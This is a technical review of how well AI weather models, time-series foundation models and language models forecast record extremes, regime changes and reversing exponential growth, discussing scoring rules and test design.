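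*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compares two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. For heat records three days ahead in 2022, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than the ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. A standard statistical correction improved the ensemble's score by only 14%.

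Depending on the lead time, between 39% and 45% of the actual heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The range was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. This measure includes only actual records, so an ensemble could do well on it by spreading its forecasts too widely. But the Brier scores cover all cases, and the AI models did not overpredict records much. Records happened about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, and 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted.

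Google trained WeatherNext 2 on CRPS, so its results are good evidence that minimising an average proper score doesn't always make a model give rare extremes too little probability. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that record weather in one place may resemble weather the model has already seen somewhere else. A new kind of financial crisis may have no such precedent, so the results are weaker evidence about breaks in economic data.

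Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, against the physics-based ensemble. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18% to 34% lower for heat records and 34% to 41% lower for cold records. When the researchers raised the heat threshold above the old record by twice the usual year-to-year variation in that month's maximum, the AI ensembles' advantage grew to between 55% and 62%.

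But only 28 cases were that hot, and several may have come from the same heatwave. Much of the gain came from cases below the threshold, because the physics-based ensemble had predicted such extreme heat about eight times too often. On those 28 hot cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it does not show that a model predicts the most extreme heat well when it occurs.

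The results for wind were less consistent. Three of the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one at the record threshold, but two of those three did worse than it at the most extreme threshold ten days ahead. The fourth, a small version of Google's GenCast, was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble even at the record threshold two days ahead.

### What remains disputed

The rankings also depend on which data count as the truth. Nobody measures the weather at every grid point, so researchers use reconstructions that combine measurements with a physics-based model. The AI models learned mainly from one called ERA5, while HRES starts from the European Centre's operational analysis. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

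Their main results use the operational analysis. When scored against ERA5 instead, the two AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble predicted records better three days ahead. When scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better than the ensemble, though by less than in the main results. Their Brier scores for records three days ahead were 10% and 7% lower than the ensemble's.

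Van Velthoven and colleagues also rescored the 2020 forecasts from the original study's models. For heat and cold records in ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors when scored against ERA5, but HRES did best when scored against the operational analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on actual records with either dataset. The original conclusion therefore looks fairly secure for the strength of record winds in single forecasts, but not for temperature.

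The choice of data may also help explain why HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times. Weather is relatively easy to predict at those lead times, so the forecaster's dilemma should have less effect. But forecast errors are also small, so differences between the reconstructions matter more.

Messori and colleagues still conclude from 73 peer-reviewed studies that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models, although they call this evidence narrower than the evidence on ordinary extremes. Their formal review excludes preprints, including the June and October replies, which mostly cover a single year. None of these studies shows how well AI models would forecast weather unlike anything in their training data from any part of the world.

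### How to test a forecaster on breaks

These results suggest a procedure for testing other forecasters. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model of unemployment misses recessions.

1. Define the break and choose the cases before looking at the outcomes. The break could be a rise in unemployment of at least half a point within six months, and the test could include every month since 1985. To concentrate on risky periods, select months by something known at the time, such as a fall in new orders or a high forecast probability, and keep the months in which no recession followed. Give the model the figures published by that date, since agencies often revise economic data later.

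2. Ask each forecaster for a whole distribution. If a model gives only a single number, use its errors in earlier years to build a distribution around its forecasts, and do the same for its competitors. Otherwise the test may mistake a smooth point forecast for too low a probability of a break.

3. Calculate the ordinary CRPS or log loss over all cases, then the threshold-weighted CRPS for large rises in unemployment. Set the threshold low enough for the data to include several separate recessions, because a test with none will favour the model that gives them the lowest probability. Report how much of any difference comes from months followed by a break and how much from the others.

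4. Report misses and false alarms together for several warning levels. If protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10, a user should act whenever the probability of a break is above 10%, so misses and false alarms at that level matter most to that user. Compare the total probability the model gave to breaks with the number that happened.

5. Compare the model with simple baselines. One should predict no change from the latest value and another should continue the recent trend, each with a spread based on its past errors. Add a forecaster that always gives a break its historical frequency. The spread must extend beyond the largest past change, because a baseline built only from past values gives any new record a probability of zero and is too easy to beat. If the model beats these baselines on ordinary CRPS but not on the threshold-weighted score, it may have learned to predict normal months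 without learning anything useful about recessions.

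## Test numerical forecasters during transitions

Time-series foundation models do well on average. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), three of them had a lower average quantile loss than all the statistical methods and other neural networks listed on GIFT-Eval, a large collection of forecasting tasks. But such an average covers mostly ordinary periods. To test the models on changes of regime, researchers need a series that changes regime often, and traffic on a busy freeway does so almost every day.

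### Fast and slow traffic

At freeway sensors where congestion is common, speeds cluster near 65 and 18 miles per hour (mph), because traffic usually either flows or jams. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained models on data from such sensors: Chronos-T5 (the original Chronos), Chronos-Bolt and Salesforce's Moirai.

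Their data came from 207 sensors in Los Angeles in 2012 and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017, with a reading every five minutes. In each area, they drew three random samples of 30 sensors from the 50 most congested. The models received the previous 14 hours of speeds and forecast up to an hour ahead, without retraining. The researchers called a case free-flowing if every speed in the target period was above 55 mph, congested if every speed was below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise.

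They also tested a simple historical lookup, which draws 100 outcomes from what followed the current speed at the same sensor in the training data. The table shows the results for forecasts an hour ahead. Errors are average absolute errors in mph, and coverage is the share of transition outcomes that fell inside the 90% interval.

| Area | Forecaster | Error, all cases | Error, transitions | Coverage, transitions |
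|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Historical lookup | 12.90 | 9.47 | 82% |
| | Chronos-T5 | 5.77 | 9.83 | 68% |
| | Chronos-Bolt | 6.20 | 9.99 | 69% |
| | Moirai | 5.84 | 9.72 | 80% |
| Bay Area | Historical lookup | 3.11 | 11.05 | 82% |
| | Chronos-T5 | 3.07 | 11.04 | 65% |
| | Chronos-Bolt | 3.04 | 11.11 | 55% |
| | Moirai | 3.09 | 11.33 | 72% |

In the Bay Area, the models' errors averaged about 11 mph in transitions and 3 mph overall. The overall average hides the larger errors because only about one case in six was a transition, judging by the averages. The models' 90% intervals were also too narrow in transitions. They contained close to 90% of outcomes in free-flowing traffic, but Chronos-Bolt's contained only 55% in Bay Area transitions. Some of that shortfall may be because Amazon trained Chronos-Bolt on quantiles from 10% to 90%, whereas a 90% interval runs from the 5% to the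 95% quantile.

Even the best possible forecast can have an average error of 11 mph. If traffic has a 23% chance of being at 18 mph in an hour and will otherwise be at 65 mph, forecasting 65 mph minimizes the expected absolute error, which is still 0.23 × 47 = 10.8 mph. The lookup's errors in transitions were about as large as the models', which suggests that neither could predict which way the traffic would go.

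### Cases chosen by their outcome

The bigger problem with the coverage figures is the forecaster's dilemma again, this time applied to intervals. The study identified transitions by what happened in the target period, so some of the failure is built into the test. Suppose traffic moving at 65 mph has a 4% chance of jamming within the hour. A perfect forecaster's 90% interval can leave out the jam, because it excludes the lowest 5% of outcomes. The interval would still contain the actual speed nine times out of ten overall, but the study would count the jams as congestion or transitions, and the interval would miss all of them.

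The lookup gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It draws directly from past outcomes, yet its intervals also contained only 82% of transitions. Moirai's coverage in Los Angeles was only one point lower than the lookup's. Chronos-Bolt's in the Bay Area was 27 points lower, which is better evidence of a fault. But the comparison favours the lookup, which uses only the current speed. Its intervals should therefore be wide, and wide intervals do well when a test consists mainly of surprises. A fairer test would choose cases by the current speed and the time of day.

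The models also had only 14 hours of data to work from, less than they could have used. For a forecast at 6:45 a.m., when the morning rush starts, that data began at 4:45 p.m. the previous day and so left out the previous morning's rush. The lookup, by contrast, used months of data from the same sensor. Chronos-T5 can take 512 values as input, or nearly 43 hours of this data, so a longer history might have helped.

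### Mixing in past outcomes

Wang and colleagues repaired the forecasts without retraining the models. For each sensor and current speed, they calculated how often traffic had later been free-flowing, congested or in between. They then replaced some of a model's 100 sampled forecasts with past outcomes, replacing more where regime changes had been more common. They kept the model's own samples when traffic had almost never slowed from the current speed. They tuned the overall share of replacements on ten test windows, which they excluded from the results.

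This raised coverage in transitions by 10 to 16 points for the two Chronos models and by 3 to 4 points for Moirai. The largest gain was for Chronos-Bolt in the Bay Area, from 55% to 71%. But it made the intervals roughly 50–80% wider, and the study includes no proper score that would show whether the extra coverage was worth the extra width.

An interval from 10 to 70 mph is centred on 40 and contains outcomes near both 15 and 65. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' argument that width alone cannot solve the problem because a wider interval centred on 40 would still miss those outcomes. A standard method that widens intervals after recent misses raised coverage by only 0.5 to 3 points, but it may not have widened them enough. The repair's practical advantage is that it adds slow speeds only where the sensor's history makes them likely, though it cannot help with a kind of break that the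 history does not contain.

### How developers trained these models

According to the traffic study, all three models produced forecasts with a single peak at about 30–45 mph, speeds at which traffic rarely stays. Training with squared error would explain a single-number forecast in that range, but none of the three models was trained that way.

| Model | Training loss | Output | Can it show two peaks? |
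|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 1.0 | Squared error | One number per date | No |
| Chronos-T5 | Log loss on bins | Sampled paths | Yes |
| Chronos-Bolt | Quantile loss | Nine quantiles per date | Roughly |
| Moirai (original version) | Log loss on a mixture | A mixture of four distributions | Yes |

To train Chronos-T5, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024, *Chronos*) divided each series by the average absolute value in its history, then sorted the results into equally wide bins between −15 and 15. The network assigns each bin a probability, and training minimises log loss. Log loss doesn't reward near misses, so if traffic can only be at 18 or 65 mph, placing any probability on 40 raises the expected loss. Ansari and colleagues note that the model can learn distributions of any shape, including ones with several peaks.

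Moirai, introduced in *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024), outputs a weighted mixture of four standard distributions: a Student's t (a bell curve with heavy tails), a log-normal, a negative binomial and a very narrow normal. Two of these can be centered on different values, such as two different speeds. Both Moirai and the later version in *Moirai-MoE* (2024) are trained with log loss on the mixture.

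Even nine quantiles can show two peaks. If the chance of a jam is 45%, the four lowest quantiles should be near 18 and the five highest near 65.

Squared error therefore cannot have caused the failures in the traffic study. The losses that developers did use reward a forecaster for putting its probability at the two likely speeds, so the training data, imperfect learning and the short history are more plausible causes. The study shows the distribution of actual speeds but not of the forecasts, so the forecasts may not have had a single peak. We cannot tell from coverage, because one broad peak and two narrow ones can have the same 90% interval, but the conclusion about squared error does not depend on the forecasts' shape.

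The training data are a plausible cause of Chronos-T5's errors. Amazon made 10 million training series by averaging up to three real series with random weights, and added a million artificial ones that combined trends, smooth curves and repeating patterns. None of the artificial patterns the paper describes is a sudden, lasting jump. Averaging also shrinks real jumps. If one series jumps by 10 and two others stay calm, their equally weighted average jumps by 3.3. But a third of the 10 million series came from a single real series, so some full-sized jumps remained. Small networks learn to detect switches when their training data contain enough of them, but nobody has retrained Chronos-T5 with more sudden changes to see whether its traffic forecasts improve.

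The loss affects what a single-number forecast looks like. Yu and colleagues gave three models a series in which each value was equally likely to be 0 or 1. TimesFM, trained on squared error, forecast values near the mean of 0.5. Chronos-Bolt also forecast values between 0 and 1, all of which are medians for this series. Chronos-T5 forecast either 0 or 1, which looks more realistic but is only a guess. When the series alternated predictably, all three models forecast it about equally well.

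### Repeating the past

Chronos-T5 can also produce sharp forecasts by copying. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, tested it on 135 chaotic systems, which are sets of equations whose solutions never exactly repeat and in which small errors grow quickly. Its forecasts tended to be better when the last 30 values closely resembled an earlier part of the history. This link was weaker for N-BEATS, a network trained separately on each system. When the researchers altered the systems so that the past became a poorer guide to the future, Chronos-T5's accuracy fell steadily.

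A year later, the same researchers turned copying into a forecasting rule that needs no training. It takes the last few values, finds the most similar earlier stretch and repeats what followed it. In *Context Parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025), this rule predicted the chaotic systems better on average than Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai when each had 512 values of history. The rule needed about a millionth of Chronos-T5's computing power. Chronos-T5 did better with short histories, so it must do more than copy.

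TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt often drifted towards a flat line at the mean instead. A flat line is the right point forecast for a chaotic series far enough ahead, because nobody can predict the details. But at shorter range, the models missed patterns visible in the history. On recordings from 28 connected electronic circuits, the copying rule had an average error of 0.08 over 50 steps, compared with 0.11 for Chronos-T5, 0.20 for TimesFM and 0.35 for Chronos-Bolt. Zhang and Gilpin attribute Chronos-T5's advantage over TimesFM partly to its loss, which rewards keeping several possible outcomes.

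A model can predict a sudden change by copying only if the history contains a similar one. For example, it can predict an abrupt traffic slowdown by copying an earlier morning when traffic suddenly slowed.

### Following a false change

Recent history can also mislead a model that relies heavily on it. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) damaged the histories given to 21 models on six energy and weather datasets. Some of the damage was local, such as a brief spike. In the most destructive version, the trend, level, seasonal pattern and volatility all changed partway through, and blocks of data were missing around the change. The table shows squared error on undamaged data and the median increase in error after two kinds of damage.

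| Model | Error, undamaged (rank of 21) | Increase after a brief shock | Increase after a false regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.52 (2nd) | 8% | 87,000% |
| Chronos | 0.61 (11th) | 3% | 69,000% |
| Moirai | 0.68 (13th) | 2% | 46,000% |
| iTransformer | 0.53 (3rd) | 11% | 38,000% |
| Repeating the last value | 1.24 (21st) | 0% | 27,000% |
| LSTM | 0.73 (14th) | 0% | 9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that foundation models are the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile. Only TimesFM was near the top on clean data, but all three foundation models had the largest increases in error after a false regime change.

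However, the test does not show that they handle real breaks badly, because TS-Fault damages only the history and scores every forecast against the original future, in which the change never happened. Suppose a series appears to rise by 12 just before the forecast. A model that accepts the new level has a squared error of 144 if the rise was false and 0 if it was real, and these errors are reversed for a model that ignores the rise. TS-Fault includes only false rises. The LSTM, a recurrent network, looked robust here because it hardly reacted to the damage, but it would probably have done poorly after a real change.

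These foundation models followed the false change, which is evidence against the idea that such models smooth over every sudden change. With the most severe damage, their average squared errors were between 320 and 358, compared with 284 for repeating the last value. This suggests that they also continued the false trend, which is closer to over-extrapolation than to smoothing.

Real changes can last. In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) give the example of the COVID-19 lockdowns, when electricity use changed for a sustained period and the errors of demand models grew to several times their usual size. A model that adapted quickly to the new pattern would have had an advantage. Some evidence suggests that foundation models do this. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*,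 Jetwiriyanon (2025) tested Chronos, Moirai and a model called TimeGPT on economic data with breaks. These models lost accuracy during rapid shocks but recovered faster than classical models.

### Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5

Newer models mostly predict quantiles. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) notes that TimesFM produced single numbers in versions 1.0 and 2.0 but quantiles in version 2.5. The traffic study didn't include TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2, but other researchers have tested both on artificial regime changes.

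*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) tested forecasting models on a zigzag that rises or falls by 1 each step and reverses direction at regular intervals, with almost no noise. The models received 200 steps and forecast the next 200. Chronos-2 continued the zigzag when reversals were up to 25 steps apart but failed when they were 50 or more steps apart. TimesFM-2.5 failed even at 25.

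When reversals are 100 steps apart, the history contains only one, so no forecaster could know that they occur regularly. When they are 25 steps apart, the history contains seven, so a lack of examples is a less convincing explanation for TimesFM-2.5's failure. Jander and colleagues cannot tell whether the models failed because the intervals were long or because the history showed too few reversals. They suspect the cause is the training data, which for both models seems to consist largely of trends and cycles.

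They also report that both models overestimate persistence, meaning how closely each value follows the one before, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers compared the persistence of the models' forecasts with that of the actual series, using noisy series that kept returning to zero. The forecasts were nearly flat lines, which are the correct mean forecasts for most of these series.

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by including series with no randomness, such as straight lines, exponential curves and repeating waves. On trends and waves, the real series moved on average about 1.9 times as much as the forecasts of Chronos-2 and Toto, another foundation model, and 2.2 times as much as Moirai's. Uncertainty cannot justify this much smoothing when the pattern is exactly predictable. Exponential growth was especially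 difficult. After the researchers trained Chronos-2 further on exponential series, using its developers' own code, its percentage error on such series fell by more than half. The model's design therefore allows better forecasts of exponential growth than its original training produced.

The same paper tested whether the models can use a perfect warning by giving each one a second series that showed the target's future values. On random walks, Chronos-2 barely used the warning. Compared with the error from simply repeating the last value, its error was 1.02 times as large without the second series and 0.98 times as large with it.

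The results were similar with real data from two gauges on the Delaware River, where changes in water level reach the downstream gauge about 14 hours after the upstream one. Adding the upstream gauge's data reduced Chronos-2's error by 6%. It reduced the error of DLinear, a model with only 840 parameters, by 24%, which made the two models almost equally accurate. Further training on artificial series with warning signs reduced Chronos-2's errors on such series by 17–24%. But when Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on all 28 of their patterns together, it improved only slightly overall and still made little use of the warnings.

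## Test language-model forecasters on growth that may break

Chronos-2 and similar numerical models often forecast too little growth for exponential series, even perfectly regular ones. Language models can forecast too much. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models made worse long-range forecasts of series that grow faster and faster and may then reverse. Six months later, an overlapping team, also led from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that more capable models generally forecast better. The teams used different questions, models and scores, but their results directly conflict on one strategy game.

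### Growth that reverses

Merrill and colleagues tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. For each question, a model gave five quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which the researchers scored with CRPS. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' forecast accuracy and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

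Some questions came from FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers let the computer play against itself, paused each game and gave the models a written report on it. The models forecast quantities such as each civilization's territory and treasury, which usually grow but can collapse in a war.

The researchers also simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models received 60 days of rising case numbers, with no label, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, the models forecast series that grew in a straight line before a sudden fall. The researchers also used real data on COVID-19, US house prices, hyperinflation and measles, again without labels.

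| Series | Forecast distance | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeCiv, six quantities | Longest of seven | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth, then a fall | 210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | Up to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
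| 12 hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

More capable models did better at short range. The correlation between capability and performance was +0.67 at the shortest distance in FreeCiv and +0.64 for measles two weeks ahead. Influenza showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its epidemics rise less steeply.

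Continuing a trend for too long produces much larger errors when growth is exponential than when it is linear. An epidemic's daily case count growing by 5% a day would be about 28,000 times as large after 210 days. If the epidemic ends before then, a strong model that detects the exponential pattern and continues it will forecast far too many cases. A weaker model that misses the pattern may forecast a modest rise and end up close to the truth by luck.

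Three of the real data sets exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose them knowing that growth had broken. The house-price histories, for example, stop in December 2005, just before the crash. A test made up of reversals favours any model that predicts less growth, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. The simulated epidemics all reverse too, and the researchers did not test exponential growth that continues, so nobody can tell from these data how much the stronger models would have gained if the trend had held.

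The FreeCiv and measles results are better evidence, because the researchers did not pick cases by whether growth reversed. But both intervals only just exclude zero. The FreeCiv result also depends heavily on the treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. Among the four quantities most prone to decline, leaving out the treasury weakens the correlation to −0.26, which is not statistically significant. For measles 16 weeks ahead, leaving out three models made by Mistral halves the correlation to −0.20.

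Most models in the tests on numerical series used as little reasoning as their settings allowed, but that probably doesn't explain the result. When the researchers let three of the strongest models reason at length about measles, the models' scores on forecasts 16 and 20 weeks ahead barely changed.

### Why the 90th percentile matters most

Merrill and colleagues split CRPS into a loss for each quantile. For the four FreeCiv quantities prone to decline, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest distance to −0.57 at the longest. For measles, it fell from +0.63 to −0.44. The correlation at the 10th percentile changed little. More capable models had raised their upper estimates to follow the growth but left their lower estimates about where they were.

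The models' 90th percentiles were usually too low. Averaged over the models, only 21% of measles outcomes 16 weeks ahead fell below the 90th percentile, when 90% should have. In FreeCiv, 61% did. More capable models came closer to 90% in both cases but still had worse scores.

For example, suppose ten outbreaks each reach 1,000 cases. At the 90th percentile, quantile loss adds 0.9 for every case by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for every case by which it falls short. Model A's 90th percentile is always 500, so every outcome exceeds it and the average loss is 450. Model B's is 2,000 for eight outbreaks, 900 for one and 1 million for the last. Nine of its ten forecasts are above the outcome, the correct share for a 90th percentile, but its average loss is 10,079, nearly all of it from the forecast of 1 million.

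Something similar seems to have happened with the measles forecasts. Three models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the three Mistral models averaged about 400. Although a rank correlation keeps a few terrible models from dominating the result, a model's average can still be high because of a few terrible forecasts. The study therefore shows that stronger models are more prone to occasional huge overestimates, but not that their typical forecast is too high.

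### Why Brier scores improved

On yes-or-no questions about the same FreeCiv games, more capable models got better Brier scores, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance. The researchers also used the quantile forecasts for the four quantities prone to decline to calculate the probability of an above-median outcome. Scored this way, the same forecasts had a correlation of +0.50, compared with −0.51 for CRPS, so the form of the question does not explain the difference.

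CRPS is the Brier score added up over every threshold, but the two can give different results because CRPS includes thresholds far above anything that happened. On measles, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and the Brier correlation was positive at all of them. Suppose an outbreak reaches 1,000 cases and a model had given a 25% chance of more than 1 million. At a threshold of 2,000 cases, that part of the forecast adds only 0.25² = 0.06 to the Brier score. CRPS adds the same amount at every threshold between 1,000 and 1 million, for a total of about 62,000.

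Which score is more useful depends on the decision. A hospital that will open an extra ward if cases pass 2,000 needs a good probability at that threshold, which the stronger models are better at providing. A hospital that orders supplies to match the 90th percentile could buy far more than it needs if that forecast is much too high. Testing models only on yes-or-no questions would not reveal this risk.

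### Naming the domain

A real forecaster would usually know what the numbers measure. When Merrill and colleagues told the models the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. For house prices, it rose by 0.86, from negative to positive. It became less negative for measles and the simulated epidemics but did not change for hyperinflation. Just warning the models that the trend might not continue did not help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

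The improvements for COVID-19 and house prices may come from memorized outcomes rather than better forecasting, because both episodes are heavily documented and the models had the place and date. One version of the measles test mostly avoids this problem, because the only context it gave the models was that the series described a communicable disease. Even this minimal context can help, since the correlation moved from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, though only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

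On hyperinflation, the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it well. Four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked what was happening in each country's economy at the time. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them. It still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

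### Model size and post-training

The 29 models differ in many ways besides capability, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, two with 70 billion parameters and two with 405 billion. At each size, one is a "base" model trained only to predict text, and the other is an "instruct" model that was later post-trained to follow instructions and behave well.

The researchers gave each version the start of 100 simulated epidemics and had it continue each series ten times. The table shows CRPS 210 days ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of series.

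| Version | Median CRPS | Trimmed mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70 billion, instruct | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The simulated populations had at most a million people, so the forecasts with the largest errors are physically impossible. Greater size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the larger post-trained model did worst. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The versions differed little at 16 days ahead, and on straight-line series they were about equally accurate however far ahead they forecast.

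This comparison is the study's best evidence about causes, but it has two weaknesses. The prompts contained only numbers, with no instructions or chat formatting. That is normal for a base model but unusual for an instruct model, so some of the apparent harm from post-training may come from the prompt format. The straight-line series also never fell, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of exponential growth from the effect of the reversal.

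### A thousand replays

Lee, Merrill and colleagues published a much larger test, *ForecastBench-Sim*, in November 2026. An earlier version, from June, used only FreeCiv and compared each forecast with a single continuation of the game. The November version restarts every saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. Researchers can't tell from a single outcome whether a 10% forecast that a city will burn down was too high. If the city burns down in 30 of the 1,000 replays, they can tell that it was, because the true probability is about 3%.

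The new version uses three simulators. Micropolis, an open-source release of *SimCity*, simulates 15 unmanaged cities hit by random disasters. FreeCiv supplies eight games, each paused at turn 60 and then continued to turn 210. Starsim simulates a disease spreading among 5,000 people, and the models forecast new infections 20 and 40 days ahead, with or without a vaccination campaign.

Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, including newer ones such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. They subtracted the replay distribution's loss from each model's loss. They also compared the models with simple baselines, most of which use averages from the replays of other worlds.

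| Task | Correlation with capability | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, quantities | +0.82 | 11 of 24 |
| Micropolis, likelier events (5–95%) | +0.80 | 17 of 24 |
| Micropolis, rare events (up to 5%) | +0.75 | 16 of 24 |
| Starsim, no vaccination | +0.75 | 19 of 24 |
| Starsim, with vaccination | +0.67 | 23 of 23 |
| FreeCiv, quantities | +0.59 | 0 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, after learning a new fact | +0.38 | 0 of 24 |
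| FreeCiv, rare events (up to 5%) | +0.34 | 9 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, likelier events (5–95%) | +0.18 | 0 of 24 |

All nine correlations are positive, although those for rare events and more likely ones in FreeCiv could easily be chance. But a model can outperform the others and still forecast badly. On FreeCiv quantities, the best model's loss was almost six times that of a baseline that assumed each quantity would change as it had in other games. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models did not have those other games to learn from. The epidemic test offers a fairer comparison: when there was no vaccination, a standard epidemic equation using only information in the report beat 17 of the 24 models.

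### Which claims survive

For FreeCiv quantities, Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 at the longest distance. Lee and colleagues found a positive correlation at every distance. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

| | Merrill and colleagues (May) | Lee and colleagues (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 29, with capability scores of 114–155 | 24, with capability scores of 131–162 |
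| FreeCiv outcomes | One per game | 1,000 per game |
| FreeCiv treasury | Included | Not among the forecast quantities |
| Epidemics | Unlabelled numbers, up to 210 days ahead | Disease and population described, up to 40 days ahead |

Subtracting the replay distribution's loss cannot explain the change, because it lowers every model's loss on a given question by the same amount. Dividing by the usual spread of each quantity, as Lee and colleagues did, could change the ranking by limiting the influence of quantities with large values. But Merrill and colleagues also found a negative correlation, −0.49, when they put the four quantities prone to decline on a common scale. A more likely explanation is that the later study dropped the treasury from this task. The treasury was the only FreeCiv quantity with a statistically significant negative correlation on its own. The newer models may also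 differ from the older ones.

The claim that more capable models make worse long-range forecasts therefore does not hold in general, or even for one game. It still holds in a narrower case: when given unlabelled numbers that grow exponentially, stronger models are more likely to extend the growth to absurd levels. Lee and colleagues did not repeat that test, but their epidemic results suggest that the problem can disappear when a model is given the population and forecasts only a few weeks ahead.

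In both studies, upper quantiles are usually too low. At most 25% of outcomes should exceed a correct 75th percentile, but in FreeCiv 55.8% did for forecasts made 150 turns ahead. For measles, the share was 60.4% at two weeks ahead and 82.3% at 20 weeks, and it exceeded 25% for all 28 models. The measles data cover the same 1,339 seasons in US states as the May study, so this looks like a new analysis of the same forecasts rather than independent confirmation.

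The measles forecasts were too low in most seasons, but a few were far too high. Lowering every upper quantile to prevent the very high forecasts would make the more common underestimates worse. Naming the domain may have had a similar side effect. On a smaller set of seasons forecast both ways, 85.5% of outcomes were above the forecast's 75th percentile without domain labels, compared with 91.8% with them.

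The measles figures probably overstate how often this happens in practice. The researchers kept only seasons that reached at least 50 cases, and used the complete season to choose a starting point before the peak. A model given only the first 12 weeks of data could not establish that a larger rise was coming.

### Do language models expect too much to happen?

In the simulations, language models gave rare events too much probability, whereas we would expect too little if training had taught them to ignore breaks. Rare events in Micropolis had an average true probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In FreeCiv, the true average was 2%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. More capable models overestimated less in Micropolis.

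Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They selected events that turned out to be rare in replays from the complete saved game. A forecaster with only a written report cannot always tell which events are rare, so even sensible forecasts will be too high on average for this group. The same forecasts should be too low for a group of likely events, and they were. On FreeCiv questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%, every model's forecasts were too low on average, by 7 to 33 percentage points.

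These FreeCiv forecasts were also too noisy, rather than too smooth. Individual forecasts varied about 82% as much as the true probabilities, but their correlation with the truth was only 0.19. By the rule derived earlier for squared error, a correlation that low justifies varying only 19% as much. Because the forecasts tracked the truth so weakly, the average forecast rose only from 26% for the least likely events to 38% for the most likely, even though the models gave confident individual answers.

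On real questions, older models leaned towards "yes". Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. On average, the models overstated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging their forecasts would remove little of the error.

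Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested for a similar bias without waiting for outcomes. They described 60 situations to models, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. For 14 of 16 models, the total exceeded 100% by 4 to 17 points. For the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was below 100%.

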